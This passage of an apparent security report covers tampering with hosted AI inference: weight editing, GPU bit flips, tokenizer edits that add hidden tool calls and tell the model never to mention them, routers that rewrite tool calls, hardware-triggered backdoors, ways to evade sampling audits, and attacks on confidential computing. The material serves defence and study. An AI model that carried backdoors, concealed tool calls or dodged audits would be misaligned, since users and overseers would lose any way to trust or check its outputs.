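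A weight change can be quite narrow. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, ran a laboratory attack with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a published method for changing one fact in a model. A layer of the model multiplies an incoming vector by a weight matrix W. Let k be the vector for a certain subject, and v the output that leads to the false answer. The simplest edit of this kind is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

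Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, while any input at right angles to k gives the same output as before. Real inputs are rarely at exact right angles to k, so ROME includes a correction that limits how much the edit changes the outputs for common inputs. In an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, the edit changes up to 67 million numbers, about 0.1% of a 70-billion-parameter model.

In this test, a malicious Python module, which a customer might install along with other software, rewrote the weights in GPU memory. Stojaczyk and Tinoco work for Stealthium, which sells the sensor that detected the attack. The sensor traces each GPU operation back to the program code that caused it. An operator who wrote to memory from outside the virtual machine would not run such a program, so this type of sensor might have nothing to trace.

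### Bit flips from another customer's program

Rowhammer, the bit-flipping attack behind GPUBreach, needs no privileges on the host. *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first to demonstrate it on NVIDIA GPUs with GDDR6, a type of memory common in workstation cards. Osborne (2026) recounts in *AI's hidden attack surface* that a single flipped bit cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

One bit can do this because of how computers store fractions. In the common 16-bit format, five of the bits hold an exponent, and a positive number has the value

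2<sup>e − 15</sup> × (1 + m/1024),

where e is the exponent and m comes from the last ten bits. The number 0.5 has e = 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the first of those five bits gives 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2<sup>15</sup> = 32,768. That one huge value then swamps everything the layer computes. Flipping the last bit of m would change 0.5 to about 0.5005, which would hardly matter.

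A model that is wrong 99.9% of the time is useless, and its owner will soon notice. The attacker also can't choose freely which bits to flip, because only some memory cells are weak enough. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that another customer could sabotage a model than that they could steer it towards a chosen answer.

The later attacks targeted the machine as well as the model. GPUBreach changed the tables that control which program may use which part of GPU memory. According to *GPUThor* (2026), GDDRHammer produced 34 times as many bit flips as GPUHammer by hammering rows from both sides, while GeForge produced only 1.1 times as many. Error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair small errors, had been enough to stop all four attacks.

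The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that the GPUThor attack got past ECC, the memory's error correction, and gained root access, meaning full administrative control, on the host machine. A customer with root access on a shared server has much the same power over the other customers on it as the cloud operator's own staff. The demonstration used a workstation card. The largest hosted models mostly run on data-centre GPUs such as the H100, which use a different type of memory, so the result may not carry over to them.

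An operator has little use for Rowhammer, since someone who controls the host has easier ways to write to memory and can choose exactly what to write.

### Tampered tokenizers

The tokenizer's table, which maps numbers to text, is an ordinary text file, and editing it changes a model's output without changing the weights. *Tampered Tokenizers* (Holmes, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company HiddenLayer edited one entry. The model still produced the same numbers, but one of them now stood for different text.

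HiddenLayer picked tokens that appear predictably. One edit changed the punctuation found in every web address, so that requests, and any passwords in them, passed through the attacker's server. Another turned a harmless command for listing files into one that deleted a file of secrets. The third altered the bracket that closes a list of tool calls to add a call that sent out the system's access keys. It also gave the model an instruction never to mention the extra call.

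In each case the rest of the output was normal. HiddenLayer knew of no public scanner that looked for this kind of change. The edit survives fine-tuning, so it can carry over from one altered file to every model built on it.

The attacker in HiddenLayer's scenario is an outsider who uploads a poisoned model to a public site and waits for people to download it. Holmes recommends that publishers sign every file in a model, and that servers refuse to load files with a missing or invalid signature. These measures work well against a dishonest publisher, but a cloud operator could leave the signed file alone and edit the table in CPU memory after the server loads it.

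### Intermediaries that rewrite answers

Many agents reach models through a router, a service that offers several providers' models at one address. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the router ends the client's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the provider. The router therefore handles every prompt, answer and tool result in plaintext, and the agent cannot tell whether the provider's response has been changed or replaced.

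*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) considers a router that changes a model's harmless response before a coding agent uses it. In prompt injection, by contrast, someone hides instructions in a web page or document to influence what the model produces. Training the model to resist hostile instructions would not help against the router, because the router changes the response after the model has produced it.

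Some LLM routers already tamper with tool calls. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu et al., 2026) describes a malicious router, built for research, that carried out four classes of attack on four public agent frameworks. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, 1 of the 28 paid routers (3.6%) and 8 of the 400 free ones (2%) that the researchers examined in the wild injected malicious code into tool calls. A single paid case is weak evidence about the paid market as a whole. These routers are the only evidence cited here of tampering outside a laboratory. They were run by small third-party services, which have far less to lose than Amazon or Microsoft.

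Liu tested three defences that a customer can install without the provider's help. A policy gate blocks every tool call that the rules do not allow. A transparency log keeps a record that nobody can edit undetected, which helps after the damage is done. The third defence screens responses for anything unusual. Crosley reports in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* that it flagged 89.0% of plain injections but only about half of those designed to evade it. An attacker who can try again after each failure would get past such a screen fairly quickly.

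A better remedy would be for the provider to sign each response, so that the client could check a tool call against what the provider sent. Liu's team found no major provider that did so. Even with signing, a cloud operator that could read the provider's signing key from memory could sign any response, including an altered one.

### A false account balance

Suppose a small firm has an agent that pays its bills. The firm tells it to pay an £8,000 invoice if the account holds enough money.

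1. The model outputs a tool call that asks the bank's program for the balance.
2. The program returns "Available balance: £1,240.50".
3. An insider who controls the server's memory changes this to "Available balance: £12,405.00" before the text reaches the model.
4. The model compares the figure with the invoice and orders the payment.
5. The agent reports that it has paid the invoice from a balance of £12,405.00.

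The bank then either refuses the payment or lets the account go £6,759.50 overdrawn.

The model could not have detected this. Its output depends only on its weights, random sampling and the text it received, and that text would have been the same if the firm really had £12,405.00. A larger model or a longer chain of reasoning would not help unless something else in the conversation contradicted the false figure.

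The user is hardly better able to notice the change, because the tool result, the reasoning and the final report all agree. To discover it, the user has to check the balance another way, such as in the bank's own app. Calling the same tool again doesn't give the agent an independent check, because the insider can change that result too.

### What a signature from the bank would fix

The bank could sign its result with a private key, and the agent's software could check the signature with the matching public key. Changing even one digit of the balance would make the check fail.

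The check has to run inside a TEE, such as a confidential virtual machine. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) notes that a TEE protects the integrity of data as well as its confidentiality. On an ordinary virtual machine, the insider could let the check succeed and then change the balance, or edit the program so that every check succeeded. The model must run under the same protection, or the insider could alter the text on its way from the check to the GPU.

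| Attempt | Does the signed result stop it? |
|---|---|
| Change the balance on its way to the model | Yes |
| Send an old but genuine balance | Yes, if the signature covers a one-off number from the request |
| Send the balance of another account | Yes, if the signature covers the account number |
| Withhold the result | No, although the agent can refuse to act without it |
| Make the bank's own database wrong | No |
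| Steal the bank's signing key | No |
| Hide hostile instructions in a genuine payment reference | No |
| Change the payment order after it leaves the TEE | No, the order needs its own signature |

If the bank rents ordinary virtual machines, an insider at its cloud operator might steal the bank's signing key by copying it from memory, then sign false balances that pass every check.

An ordinary encrypted connection that ended inside the TEE would stop someone from changing the balance in transit. The signature is mainly useful when the result passes through a router or a database before reaching the TEE, or when the firm later needs to prove what the bank sent. Most tool results are unsigned. A web search, for example, returns text from many sites, few of which sign their pages.

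### Comparing answers with a reference model

A customer with no access to the server can still test the hosted model by sending it prompts and comparing its answers with those of a trusted copy. Sampling is random, so two unaltered copies will often give different answers to the same prompt, and the tester has to compare the whole distribution of answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. If x stands for answers from the service, y for answers from the reference copy, and s for a score of how similar two texts are, then the discrepancy is

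average s(x, x′) + average s(y, y′) − 2 × average s(x, y).

When both sets of answers come from the same model, answers are about as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is near zero. With an average of only ten samples per prompt, the test detected a range of changes with a median success rate of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

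The tester chooses the false-alarm rate, commonly 5%. At that rate, one or two of 31 honest services would fail by chance, so the eleven failures are far too many to be chance. But a provider can fail the test without meaning to deceive anyone, for example by rounding the weights to save memory or running them with different software. The test also needs a trusted copy of the model, which customers can get only if the model is open.

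### Recomputing a sample of answers

An auditor who has the weights can check individual answers by running the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model and comparing the results with a record the service made when it generated the answer. The check takes a single parallel pass, which is much faster than generating the answer token by token.

In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) had the service store a fingerprint of its hidden states. In their tests, checks against the fingerprint caught every changed model, prompt and numerical format and raised no false alarms. A fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 KB for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Anthropic's safety roadmap mentions a prototype with a similar purpose, to check whether answers came from a particular set of weights.

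The comparison has to allow some tolerance because different GPUs add the same numbers in different orders and round them slightly differently. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) reports that the security firm CertiK showed how an attacker can exploit these differences. Its Weight2Shell technique hides a backdoor in a model that triggers an agent's tool calls only on particular hardware. A developer could test the model on one kind of GPU, find nothing wrong, and then deploy it on another kind where the backdoor works.

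Checking every answer would add a full extra pass for each, so an auditor would normally take a sample. If the auditor checks a random share q of all answers and the operator has altered m of them, the chance of checking at least one altered answer is

1 − (1 − q)<sup>m</sup>.

| Altered answers | Chance of checking at least one, at q = 1% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

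A provider that swaps in a cheaper model to save money has to do it thousands of times, so a random check of 1% of answers would almost certainly include some of the swapped ones. An insider who wants to change only one payment has a 99% chance of avoiding that check. Raising q, the fraction of answers checked, improves the chance of catching the insider but also produces more false alarms. On a service with a million answers a day, checking 1% means 10,000 checks, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would leave ten false alarms to investigate every day.

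### Why a rare change gets through

Tests from outside are weaker still against a change that takes effect only on a trigger. In *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a warning that a model with a backdoor can pass its evaluations and answer every normal request until a rare phrase, a customer's name or a future date triggers the backdoor. If the trigger occurs in one of every million ordinary prompts, a tester who sends 10,000 prompts has a 1% chance of meeting it. A 95% chance takes about three million prompts. At 1,000 tokens each and an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that would cost about $30,000 per round of testing.

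Even this assumes that the tester's prompts resemble the victim's. An operator can limit the change to one customer's account, and then no number of prompts from another account will reveal it. The operator could also recognise the auditor's account and send it unaltered answers.

Recomputation misses other kinds of tampering. In the bank balance example, the auditor would feed the recorded conversation, including the false £12,405.00, into the trusted copy and get a perfect match, because the model responded correctly to the text it received. A tampered tokenizer can also pass if the auditor compares only token numbers and not the text that reached the customer. A match also doesn't rule out biased sampling unless the service has to commit to its random numbers in advance.

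A cryptographic hash detects changes to the weights more reliably than sampling answers does. It reduces the weights to a short fingerprint, and changing even one bit produces a different fingerprint, however rarely that bit would affect an answer. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) runs such checks on the GPU, alongside the model, to avoid the slow transfer of large files to the CPU. Repeating the check during service would limit how long an altered copy could stay in use, but an insider could change the weights after one check and restore them before the next. An insider who controls the program that computes the hash can also make it return the expected value.

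## Laboratory attacks on confidential computing

A trusted execution environment should block most of the attacks described so far, including reading a prompt or editing a bank balance in memory. Researchers test this by attacking these environments with the access a machine's owner would have. They have mainly targeted Intel's SGX, which protects a single program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines. Some attacks have succeeded against each of the three, but they differ considerably in what they require and what they obtain.

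### How a tokenizer gives away the text

In *TDXRay*, a paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues recovered users' prompts from a TDX virtual machine without decrypting any of its memory, by watching which parts the tokenizer used.

The program in the experiment, llama.cpp, uses a hash map to look up the number for each piece of text. A formula assigns the piece to a bucket, and the program goes through the bucket's short list of entries until it finds a match. In the paper's example, "Hello" belongs to bucket 2,813, where the program reads the entry for "PAINT" and then the entry for "Hello". Every entry stays in the same place in memory, so the places the program reads depend on the text. Anyone who can see which places it reads, and knows which entry is where, can work out the words.

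The hypervisor can't read the vocabulary entries, but it manages the guest's memory in blocks called pages. TDX lets it block a page temporarily, for example to move the guest to another server. If the guest tries to use a blocked page, the processor stops it and passes the page's address to the hypervisor. This address narrows the search to about 59 vocabulary entries. The host gets the remaining information from the processor's cache, a small store of recently used memory that it shares with the guest. A host that tries to read a protected address gets no data, but the attempt takes longer if the guest has just used that 64-byte piece of memory. Hornetz and colleagues found four signals of this general kind.

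The researchers measured the timing signal on three generations of Intel's Xeon server processors (Sapphire Rapids, Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids), with guests running unmodified Linux. They ran the full attack on prompts only on Granite Rapids. The attacker must first locate the vocabulary entries by sending prompts as a customer would. For Llama 3.2 this took about six hours, and the result stayed valid until the program restarted.

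### What TDXRay recovered

The researchers then tried to recover 500 questions from a public reading-comprehension dataset, observing each one only once. They scored each attempt by

similarity = 1 − (edits needed) / (length of the longer text),

where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. A second test used 500 invented customer profiles and counted a secret as recovered only if it appeared word for word in the output.

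| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of recovered questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly, out of 500 | 287 | 316 |
| Questions with similarity below 50% | 26 | 14 |
| Profiles that revealed the US Social Security number | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Profiles that revealed all the credit card details | 79.2% | 93.6% |

The raw output is messy because the tokenizer looks up many fragments it doesn't end up using. The researchers had GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, pick out the original text of the questions. The profiles did not need this step. Many of the errors were trivial, such as "Ave/" for "Ave." in an address.

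Users would be unlikely to notice the monitoring, because tokenizing a question while the host monitored the process took an average of 62 milliseconds for Llama 3.2 and 346 milliseconds for Gemma 3.

The victim was a small system with one processor core, running models of one billion parameters. A commercial server tokenizes many people's prompts on many cores, which would presumably mix up the traces, and it may use different tokenizing software that the attacker would have to study first. The results are therefore strong evidence that TDX leaves this channel open, but weaker evidence about how much text an insider could collect from a busy service.

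### What TDXRay does not recover

The attack does not recover the weights, because it shows which memory a program used but not what was in it, and the tokenizer doesn't use the weights. It also can't change anything in the guest.

The attacker needs the model's vocabulary, which is usually public if the developer started from an open model. A company with a private vocabulary built from scratch would be safe from the attack as published. Moving the model to a protected GPU would not help, because tokenizing normally still runs on the CPU. Tool outputs go through the same tokenizer as prompts, so they should be about as exposed. Hornetz and colleagues expect the model's answers to leak in a similar way when the CPU converts them back to text, but they did not test this.

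### A tokenizer with uniform memory accesses

Hornetz and colleagues propose fixing this by storing the vocabulary in a data-oblivious map, a structure whose memory accesses look the same whichever entry the program reads. The messaging service Signal already uses one to match users' contacts. In their benchmark, lookups became 53 to 369 times slower but still took only microseconds per token, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens would take a few extra milliseconds.

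The map's entries must have a fixed size, and smaller entries leave out long tokens. A 32-byte limit would exclude 3,976 of Llama 3.2's 128,256 tokens, but those made up only 0.0018% of the tokens in a large sample of Wikipedia text. The benchmark ran on a desktop processor outside TDX, so the overhead in service could differ. Converting answers back into text would need its own protection.

The paper also suggests that Intel redesign the cache or let customers switch off page blocking, which many virtual machines never need. The researchers tested neither idea. In November 2025 they notified Intel and companies that rely on confidential computing for AI, including Anthropic, Apple, Google and OpenAI. Intel excludes side channels of this type from its threat model for TDX and leaves them to application developers. AMD also reviewed the paper, and its *TDXRay* bulletin classes the techniques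 as known, documented and out of scope for AMD products.

### Software attacks that reach the data itself

Other attacks that need no physical access expose the contents of memory. *SKYFALL*, a paper for the 2027 edition of the same symposium, exploits the way AMD processors save time by using a short hash of an address to guess where in the cache its data will be. Different addresses can have the same hash, so privileged software can choose one that matches a protected address and pick up traces of the protected data. The researchers extracted the state of SEV-SNP guests this way. AMD gave the flaw a vulnerability number, CVE-2026-40671, so it evidently does not consider every side channel the customer's responsibility.

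*Mior* (2026) describes an attack on the start-up of AMD servers, when a separate security processor sets up a table that records which guest owns each page of memory. The attack changes the routing inside the chip so that the security processor's reads and writes go to a device the attacker controls instead of to memory. The start-up checks still pass, but the protections are never set up, so a malicious hypervisor can read and modify a guest's memory or forge valid attestation reports. Prompts, tool outputs and any weights in CPU memory would then be about as exposed as on an ordinary virtual machine.

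In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reported another software-only attack on AMD hardware. The attack targeted EPYC Milan server processors and extracted the root seed from which a chip derives the key that signs its attestation reports.

Vendors can sometimes fix flaws like these with new firmware. The danger then depends on how quickly operators install it and whether customers check that they have. TDXRay may be harder to block because it uses documented functions that work as Intel designed them.

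### Reading encrypted memory from the wires

Server memory comes on removable modules. An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a module and its slot, so that everything passing between the processor and the module goes through it. What it sees is encrypted, but current server processors use deterministic encryption. For data m at address a, the ciphertext is

C = E(key, a, m),

with no random number or counter in the formula. Writing the same data to the same address twice therefore gives the same ciphertext twice.

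Intel's earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory, too little for a model with 140 GB of weights. According to Chuang, Seto and colleagues in *TEE.fail*, Intel had to simplify the encryption to raise the limit to 1 TB.

An observer can build a dictionary by having known values written to memory and noting their ciphertexts. This is practical only for data with few possible values. It suits signing keys better than prompts, because signing programs often work through their secret numbers in small pieces. In ECDSA, a common signature method, the signature of a message with hash h contains two numbers, r and s, with

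s = (h + rd) / t,

where d is the private key, t is a secret random number used once, and the arithmetic is modulo a fixed prime. Anyone who learns t can calculate d = (st − h) / r. The program uses successive pieces of t to pick entries from a short table, and the ciphertexts on the wires show which entries it picked. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signature to get Intel's key.

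### Four attacks with interposers

| Attack | Hardware affected | Equipment | What the researchers obtained | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (October 2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | About $50 | Read and write access to SGX memory | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
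| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | An Intel key that certifies attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD guest | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | $159 in parts | A TDX guest's memory and forged TDX attestation | Both had advance notice |

WireTap only reads memory traffic and does not alter it. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, explains that the researchers slowed the memory down so that their second-hand instruments could keep up, then built a dictionary of the kind described above. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that extracting the key takes under 45 minutes.

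The Battering RAM device behaves normally during the server's start-up checks and later redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, according to its designers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025). In response, Intel (2025) recommended an optional mode on its newer server processors that adds cryptographic integrity checks, as extra protection against redirection. The company did not plan to issue a vulnerability number for either attack.

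Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended the listening attack to DDR5, which current servers use. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, and that theirs needed only hobbyists' tools. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, reports that the attack took about 15 minutes. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected and repeats that such attacks are out of scope. Intel has also said that it can't fix the encryption with an update. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations because it also considers such attacks out of scope.

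Battering RAM's designers expected that a more advanced device could also manipulate DDR5, according to SecurityWeek, and one did within a year. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a board that drops selected memory writes. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, and the processor cannot detect that it is out of date. By dropping specific writes on a TDX server, they gave their own virtual machine access to any address in memory.

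The researchers used this access to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the hypervisor copy its memory in readable form. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working. They then restored the original data, so the victim kept running with its attestation status unchanged. Switching a victim into debug mode this way works only in TDX's default mode. The stricter integrity mode Intel recommended the year before would prevent it, but would not stop the researchers from forging the attestation of a virtual machine they launched themselves. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls the attack the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

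### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than a leaked prompt

A leaked prompt harms one user, and a leaked encryption key exposes whatever it protects. A stolen attestation key lets an attacker make an unprotected machine look like a genuine TEE to anyone who trusts the chip the key came from.

A thief with the signing key can forge the whole attestation statement, including the fingerprints of the approved software and a public key whose private half the thief holds. The signature is valid, so the check passes. The user's software then sends its prompt to the thief, or the developer's key management service gives the thief the key that decrypts the weights. An insider could obtain a complete model this way without breaking into any machine running it.

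The fingerprints don't have to be plausible to pass the signature check. According to the forum post, the TEE.fail researchers forged a TDX statement with nonsensical fingerprints, and Intel's verification gave it the highest trust level. A careful relying party would reject those fingerprints, but the thief can copy the approved ones. The researchers point out in The Hacker News (2025) that the false machine can also return altered answers and still pass attestation.

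A thief can take the key from any genuine machine of the right type, including a second-hand server opened at home, where the guards at the cloud operator's data centre offer no protection. The thief must then redirect the victim's connection to the false machine, which is hard for most outsiders but much easier for someone who runs the network.

An attacker can sometimes divert a connection without stealing a key. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted web connection. In the attack, the client checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected systems include Meta's Private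 Processing for WhatsApp.

### Proving where a machine is

One partial remedy is to check who controls the machine as well as what it runs. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that because interposers require physical access, proof that a machine belongs to an organisation with guarded data centres is an indirect but effective defence. Intel similarly suggests that platform owners identify their own machines by their certificates. Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter version, in which users accept only particular processors known to be in secure places.

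This defence works well against an outsider using their own server. It is less effective against the cloud operator, because the organisation that vouches for the machine also employs the insider. Even so, a list of accepted processors would force the insider to extract a key from one of those processors, inside a guarded building, instead of from any server bought second-hand.

### NVIDIA's confidential GPUs

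An attack on the CPU's protection may still put the weights at risk, even though large models run mostly on the GPU. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs keep the weights in GPU memory as plaintext, even in confidential mode. Access controls stop unauthorised code from reading them. Encrypting that memory would slow down every pass through the model.

The four interposers above would not fit this memory because it sits in the same package as the GPU chip and has no slot. An attacker would have to tamper with the package itself, a long, invasive kind of attack that even the Confidential Computing Consortium mostly leaves out of scope.

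TEE.fail bypassed NVIDIA's protection without breaking into the GPU. Intel notes that the CPU and the GPU have independent TEEs, and that a different service attests each one. Software in the CPU's TEE is supposed to check the GPU and connect to it securely. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the CPU's attestation, nothing guaranteed that this software was genuine, and they presented real NVIDIA evidence from a different computer as their own. They demonstrated this on two applications, including a front end for a language model, that passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection. Intel and NVIDIA now let customers collect both sets of evidence through one service, which is more convenient but would not by itself expose a CPU attestation signed with a stolen key.

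Models too large for one GPU also send data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. *CloakLM* describes these links as encrypted and authenticated between GPUs in the same protected group, so a tap on the wires should yield only ciphertext. In tests with four B200 GPUs, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that encryption reduced the speed of direct transfers by 11 to 18% and raised the delay for a very small write from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. This slowdown gives operators some reason to leave encryption off, so customers have reason to check that it is on.

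Encryption does not hide everything about a computation. *PAGE404* (2026) studied the GH200, an NVIDIA product that joins a CPU and a GPU and can move pages of memory between them automatically. Delays in these moves let one customer estimate how many tokens another customer's model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. The attack also distinguished workloads with around 90% accuracy or better. A token count reveals far less than the text, and the attack crosses the partitions between customers rather than the separate barrier that confidential mode puts up against the host.

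None of these studies extracted weights from the memory of a GPU in confidential mode. That is mildly reassuring, but outside researchers have had less information about GPUs than about CPUs. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* pieced together details that NVIDIA's own documents cover only sparsely or in passing.

### The argument over excluded attacks

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA do not promise protection against physical attacks, and they largely exclude side channels too. Critics argue that a cloud operator can use both.

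The vendors have a reasonable case. Intel said in 2021, four years before WireTap, that its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against physical attackers and does not protect against changed or replayed data, so customers who read the documents had been warned. Protecting a terabyte of memory is much harder than protecting half a gigabyte, and Chuang and colleagues accept that vendors designed these TEEs for data centres where the operator provides physical security. Much of their criticism concerns blockchain networks, which anyone can join with a machine kept anywhere. Intel has also built some defences into TDX against side channels that it formally excludes.

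De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider. They say an interposer could get into a server through, for example, a rogue technician, tampering during shipping, or a legal order for access. KU Leuven (2025), the university behind Battering RAM, also lists data-centre maintenance staff and says the attack need not leave a trace.

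The critics have the better argument here, at least for a customer whose adversary is the cloud operator. An operator that promises physical security is asking the customer to trust its staff, which the customer was trying to avoid. The exclusions also fall short of two standards discussed earlier. The Confidential Computing Consortium says that protected hardware should withstand someone monitoring the wires between components, as WireTap and TEE.fail do. RAND's SL4 requires a TEE that resists physical attacks, which Intel and AMD say their current server processors don't offer.

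The exclusion of side channels may matter more in practice, because an engineer can exploit them remotely. Intel says application developers should write code that doesn't leak. Hornetz and colleagues object that developers lack practical tools for finding such leaks, and they published their own partly for that reason. Their oblivious tokenizer suggests that Intel's approach can work for one component, if someone finds the leak first.

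### From the laboratory to a guarded data centre

These experiments show what the hardware allows once an attacker has the necessary access. They also show that the attacker needs little money, since $159 of parts costs far less than a frontier model is worth. They do not measure how likely an insider is to get that access unnoticed, because the researchers used their own machines or test systems and none of them tried to get past the guards, cameras and access logs of a large cloud company.

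Fitting an interposer means taking a server out of service and opening it. An operator that tracks every outage and inspects its hardware might catch the change. But technicians replace faulty memory all the time, and a server could arrive with a modified module already installed. WireTap and TEE.fail also slow the memory, which monitoring could detect, while DDRop runs at full speed and takes minutes to install.

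DDRop requires control of the server's software and brief physical access to the rack. At a large cloud company, different people often have these two kinds of access, so a lone employee would need an accomplice. The company itself, or a government that can compel it, can supply both.

TDXRay does not require physical access to the server, but the attacker must load extra software into the host's operating system. This would be difficult for a single engineer if the operator allowed only reviewed and signed software on its hosts, but the operator itself could still approve the software. The operator also chooses which server runs each customer's virtual machine, so it would need to prepare only one server to watch one customer.

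## Field tests and recorded cases of data being read

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a test of whether anyone reads prompts in paid services, which laboratory attacks don't show. HD Moore is chief research officer at Dragos, a security company that specialises in industrial systems. Between July and November 2026, his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained secrets that existed nowhere else, so anyone who used a secret must have got it from the prompt.

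### How the bait worked

Security researchers call a planted secret like this a canary token. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* says the bait included web addresses and AWS keys. The keys were real, but they opened empty accounts that logged all activity. Each secret went into only one prompt, so Dragos could trace its use to that prompt, the model, the privacy setting and the router that passed the request on.

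An opened link is weaker evidence that someone read the prompt than a used key is, because search tools and abuse filters may automatically open every link they find. Some security scanners also test whether a leaked key still works, but that test doesn't require creating new users in the account.

A request may pass through several companies before it reaches a model, so the team also traced routes. It put an image link in each request, which revealed the address of every system that fetched the image. It also sent slightly broken requests. Each router wraps the error message it receives from the next system in its own, so the final message lists the whole chain. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

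### Three break-ins

Attackers had broken into at least three inference providers, the earliest in mid-July. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that none of the three companies knew until Dragos told them. The companies had handled the bait requests alongside customers' real ones, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied the real ones too.

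In the largest case, Dragos sent one provider a couple of hundred AWS keys during a few short periods in late October, each in its own request. The attacker stole every key, including some in requests that the provider had rejected before they reached a model. Dragos concludes that the attacker was copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems. KBY Technologies points out that this is an interpretation of the pattern and that nobody has confirmed the cause. If Dragos is right, the copying happened before the provider's retention settings could have had any effect.

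In the other two break-ins, some of the stolen requests had the zero data retention flag set. Moore said that a privacy flag "doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." The providers may still have kept their promise not to retain data, because that promise does not protect a prompt while the server is handling it.

The thieves wanted credentials. They made tens of thousands of calls to AWS, testing some keys within hours, searching the accounts for stored files and passwords, and trying to add users so they could get back in. Secrets from two of the providers turned up on the same rented server, which suggests that a single attacker broke into both.

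### Sellers who read their customers' prompts

Dragos next found sellers reading users' prompts without needing to break in. On one online marketplace, anyone can offer to run a model, and the cheapest offer gets the request. Some sellers listed models at very low prices, switched on the request logging that came with the software, and read what arrived. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, on a Mac in France, took the passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them.

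These sellers provided the inference for the requests they read, so this is field evidence of operators abusing their own access, though at the smallest and cheapest end of the market. A seller with no company reputation to protect and no colleagues who might notice the abuse has few of the reasons for restraint that Hodak attributed to Microsoft.

Customers' traffic could reach the marketplace without their choosing it. Dragos found another router quietly forwarding part of its traffic there. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it has stopped.

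### Links from flagged prompts

The third finding concerned a Chinese AI developer that Moore's post does not name. Between July and October, its systems fetched the secret links from more than half of the bait prompts sent to its models. They fetched links from about two thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, so the marking evidently did not prevent the links from being extracted. The developer's systems also fetched links from prompts sent to US companies that resell its models, which means those prompts were reaching the developer.

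Fetching a link doesn't prove that an employee read the prompt, but a later event did involve a person. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted the link it contained in a chat on Feishu, a workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it had found the rest in a stored copy. The people in the chat may well have been staff investigating Dragos's complaint, but someone could still find and read the prompt more than three weeks after it was sent.

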